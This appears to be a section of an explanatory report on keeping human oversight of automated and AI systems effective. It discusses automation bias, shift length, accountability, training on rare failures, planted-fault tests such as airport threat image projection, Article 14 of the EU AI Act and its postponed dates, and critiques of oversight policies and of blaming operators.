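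When decisions are dangerous, a supervisor who chooses from the software's set of possible answers should also be able to reject the whole set. Even with a guaranteed 99% probability that a set contains the right answer, as many as 100 of 10,000 sets may lack it, and a person who must choose from the set can't correct those cases. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the ones engineers used to calibrate the software. When a set contains only one answer, the software acts on it without review, even if it is wrong, so somebody should check a sample of those decisions.

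Explanations help supervisors less than their popularity suggests. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation comes from the system that may have failed, and a fluent one can make an error more convincing. Evidence from another source can help supervisors catch these errors. A finger-prick test is useful because it doesn't depend on the glucose sensor, and air traffic controllers compare the software's predictions with radar, weather reports and what pilots tell them.

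### Keeping supervisors able to act

The evidence for keeping monitoring spells short is not clear-cut. European aviation security rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by a break from the images of at least 10 minutes. But when Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners examine images for an hour, the screeners' performance stayed broadly stable. This result gives little support for hour-long spells in a quiet control room, because screeners make a decision about every bag, which may keep them more alert than someone watching a machine that requires no action.

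Very long shifts do more obvious harm, but errors can also rise when shifts are shortened. Landrigan and colleagues (2004) found that junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, than on a schedule with shorter shifts. In a larger 2020 trial in children's intensive care, doctors on shorter shifts made more serious errors, about 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79, but they also had more patients each, an average of 8.8 compared with 6.7. After adjustment for the number of patients, shorter shifts were no longer significantly associated with more errors.

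These doctors were treating patients rather than supervising AI, but the staffing problem is the same. An employer who halves a supervisor's shift without hiring anyone may double the number of systems each person supervises. Limits on shift length therefore have to be combined with limits on workload, and with spare staff for busy periods. In air traffic control, managers can split a busy sector between two controllers and merge quiet ones, so that nobody has too much or too little to do. At Überlingen, by contrast, one controller was covering two workstations.

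Giving supervisors something active to do also has mixed results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made people think about a problem before they could rely on the AI's answer. People accepted fewer wrong answers than when they were only shown explanations, but they liked the most effective versions least. In the heart-sound trial, asking for an independent judgment first did not help. The technique probably works only when the person is good enough at the task to form a useful judgment. There is better evidence for periods of manual control.

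### Giving supervisors a reason to intervene

Holding people to account can make them more careful. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students followed the automation's mistakes less often when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1998), telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The instruction may have added little because pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft.

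Accountability can also discourage intervention. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass. If each override took ten minutes of paperwork and accepting an output took none, a reviewer who doubted 30 outputs in a day would need five hours to override them all. The employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and overrides, so that neither choice means more paperwork for the reviewer.

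A supervisor may have a second job that conflicts with the first. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to hire the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. A reactor operator with a production bonus has the same kind of conflict, so somebody whose pay doesn't depend on output should have the right to stop the plant. Gaube and colleagues, working through a hiring system, also found that when two people are formally responsible for supervision, each might leave a problem to the other.

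The work itself also affects motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Faas and colleagues also followed university tutors, who valued a new feature for sharing cases with each other. Both studies were small and concerned university teaching, so they suggest what to try in a control room but don't show what would work there.

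### Practising rare failures

Letting people experience automation failures is more effective than telling them that automation can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Half of them encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that these could occur. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but not completely.

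Practice can also become too predictable. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they were required to practise regularly. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the emergencies came unexpectedly. They had practised what to do but not how to recognise when to do it, which is the skill a supervisor of a reliable AI needs most.

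Varying the exercises seems to help. Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios coped better with a later surprise than pilots whose training was predictable. Simulator training for reactor engineers should therefore include long quiet periods, misleading readings and days when nothing fails. That makes training slower and more expensive, so employers who want to save money will be tempted to schedule six emergencies in an hour.

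### Testing supervisors with planted faults

None of these measures is reliable enough for an employer to assume it has worked. Employers can test this directly by planting known faults during normal operation, without telling the supervisor when, and recording how the supervisor responds. The results provide the terms of the net-benefit calculation that are hardest to guess.

| What to measure | How to calculate it | Term |
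|---|---|---|
| Detection | Share of planted faults that the supervisor notices | d |
| Response time | Share of noticed faults in which the supervisor acts before the harm would be unavoidable | t |
| Correctness | Share of timely actions that would have prevented the harm | r |
| False alarms | Interventions per hour when the system is working correctly | w |

All four measures are necessary, because a supervisor who stopped the reactor every ten minutes would catch nearly every planted fault and score very well on the first three. The planted faults should also match the mix of real failures, including those that happen in fog or at four in the morning.

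A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many faults a supervisor catches. If a supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If a team catches 180 of 200, the range narrows to 85% to 93%. A test with 20 faults is enough to identify someone who is failing badly, but not to show that someone catches nine out of ten.

Airports have used this method for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides as usual whether the bag needs a search. If they flag the threat, a message on the screen identifies it as artificial, and they examine the bag again without it. They also see a message if they miss it. This gives managers a detection rate for each screener and gives screeners feedback they couldn't get from real bombs,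 which are far too rare.

The planted images may also improve detection of real threats, because they make threats seem less rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop volunteers from missing rare targets in a search task. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback worked. Volunteers then stayed willing to report a target during long periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback. They required less evidence before reporting a target, which also led to more false alarms, but they were no better at telling targets from other objects.

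With threat image projection, screeners may learn to recognise the artificial images instead of the threats. In a study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), screeners judged about a third of a sample of projected images to have visible flaws or to show an unrealistic situation. The method also tests only the X-ray step, not body searches or metal detectors. US airports were already using it in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport staff in 67 of 70 tests.

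A company could test people who supervise software agents in much the same way. It could insert a harmful request among the real ones and block the action even if the supervisor approves it. Remote vehicle staff could receive a recorded scene in which the suggested path is unsafe. Tests of drivers need a simulator or a closed track, because planting a fault in a moving car on a public road is unsafe. Supervisors must also treat every fault as real until they are told it is a test. Otherwise, they might dismiss a real fault as a planted one.

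### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and halt the system in a safe state. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

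These duties match three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions quite well. Their condition of fitting intentions has little direct equivalent, because the law regulates what organisations do rather than what supervisors want. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list of duties as uneven, because a stop button is very specific, while a proper understanding of a system's limits could mean almost anything. They also object that the list covers the system's output but not its input, since a clinician who doesn't know that a scan is blurred can't judge a diagnosis based on it.

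The duties do not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The new dates, which EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, sets out in full, depend on the kind of system:

- From 2 December 2027, Article 14 will apply to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, policing and running an electricity supply.
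- From 2 August 2028, it will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would include many insulin systems.
- Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Several of the fastest and most dangerous systems fall outside these dates. The Act excludes military AI. For cars, the corresponding requirements must come from EU vehicle law. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group as cars, and the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). For medical devices, the Commission may limit Article 14 where existing product law protects people at least as well. Factory robots and insulin pumps may therefore end up under different rules.

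The Act requires less evidence that supervision works than the word "effectively" suggests. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or response time and doesn't require anyone to test supervisors with planted faults. Its rule on automation bias concerns awareness, which is only a partial remedy. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000), training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the automation's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems it failed to report. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they set in advance. A regulator could argue that these tests should include the supervisor, but the Act doesn't specify whether they must.

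Technical standards could supply the missing detail, and a company that follows the EU's official ones will be presumed to comply, but they are badly late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The others, including any on human oversight, were still in development. If the standards don't define effective oversight, courts will have to decide what it means.

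The European Commission's *Article 14* sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anybody acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control where the law considers this disproportionate. Separate checks are important because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may add very little. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at catching the automation's errors.

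### Can required supervision make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what most of them require, so they offer a false sense of security. These policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed or unjust algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output. Without that official, the agency might have had to fix or abandon the algorithm.

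Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and provide evidence that the planned supervision works. A policy that promises human review would no longer be enough. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

People sometimes do catch errors in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in a US county with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a manager's approval. They had other information about the families and time to read it. The study supports supervision under those conditions, and it doesn't contradict Green's demand that agencies test whether they have them.

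Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it doesn't let supervision replace a sound system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 concerns the risks that remain after providers have met the other requirements, which cover accuracy, robustness and risk management. This is a good answer to the charge that the law permits careless design, but it is weaker as a prediction of how companies will behave, because a company that overrates its supervisors will also underrate the remaining risk.

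Sterz and colleagues warn against both rejecting supervision outright and requiring it without saying what makes it effective. Their position is closer to Green's than it sounds. If tests with planted faults show that supervisors stop most failures, the agency has the evidence Green asks for. If they stop hardly any, the agency has to improve the system, stop using it or add an automatic safeguard.

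### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how a human operator with limited control over a system can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely did, with some instruments unreliable. They put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave too little weight to the automation that had left them unprepared.

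One objection to Elish's account is that the pilots made serious mistakes and had some chance, though limited, to prevent the accident. Another crew might have saved the aircraft. The Tempe driver would also have had enough time to act if they had been watching the road. But the legal outcome in the Tempe case fits Elish's account closely. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although the company had disabled the car's emergency braking and removed the second crew member. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

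One way to divide the blame is to use Sterz and colleagues' conditions, under which a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Someone who got 0.2 seconds of warning from a system they had no other way to check would not meet those conditions, whatever their contract said. Courts may decide differently, since Sterz and colleagues don't present their account as a legal rule.

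Supervisors should keep some accountability, because the experiments with students suggest that people check automation more carefully when they have to answer for the result. A fair rule would hold supervisors to the standard that well-rested, trained people achieve in tests with planted faults. If those people stop 95% of failures of a certain kind, a supervisor who misses one should have to explain why, but if they stop only 5%, the company that relied on the supervisor should have to explain the failure.
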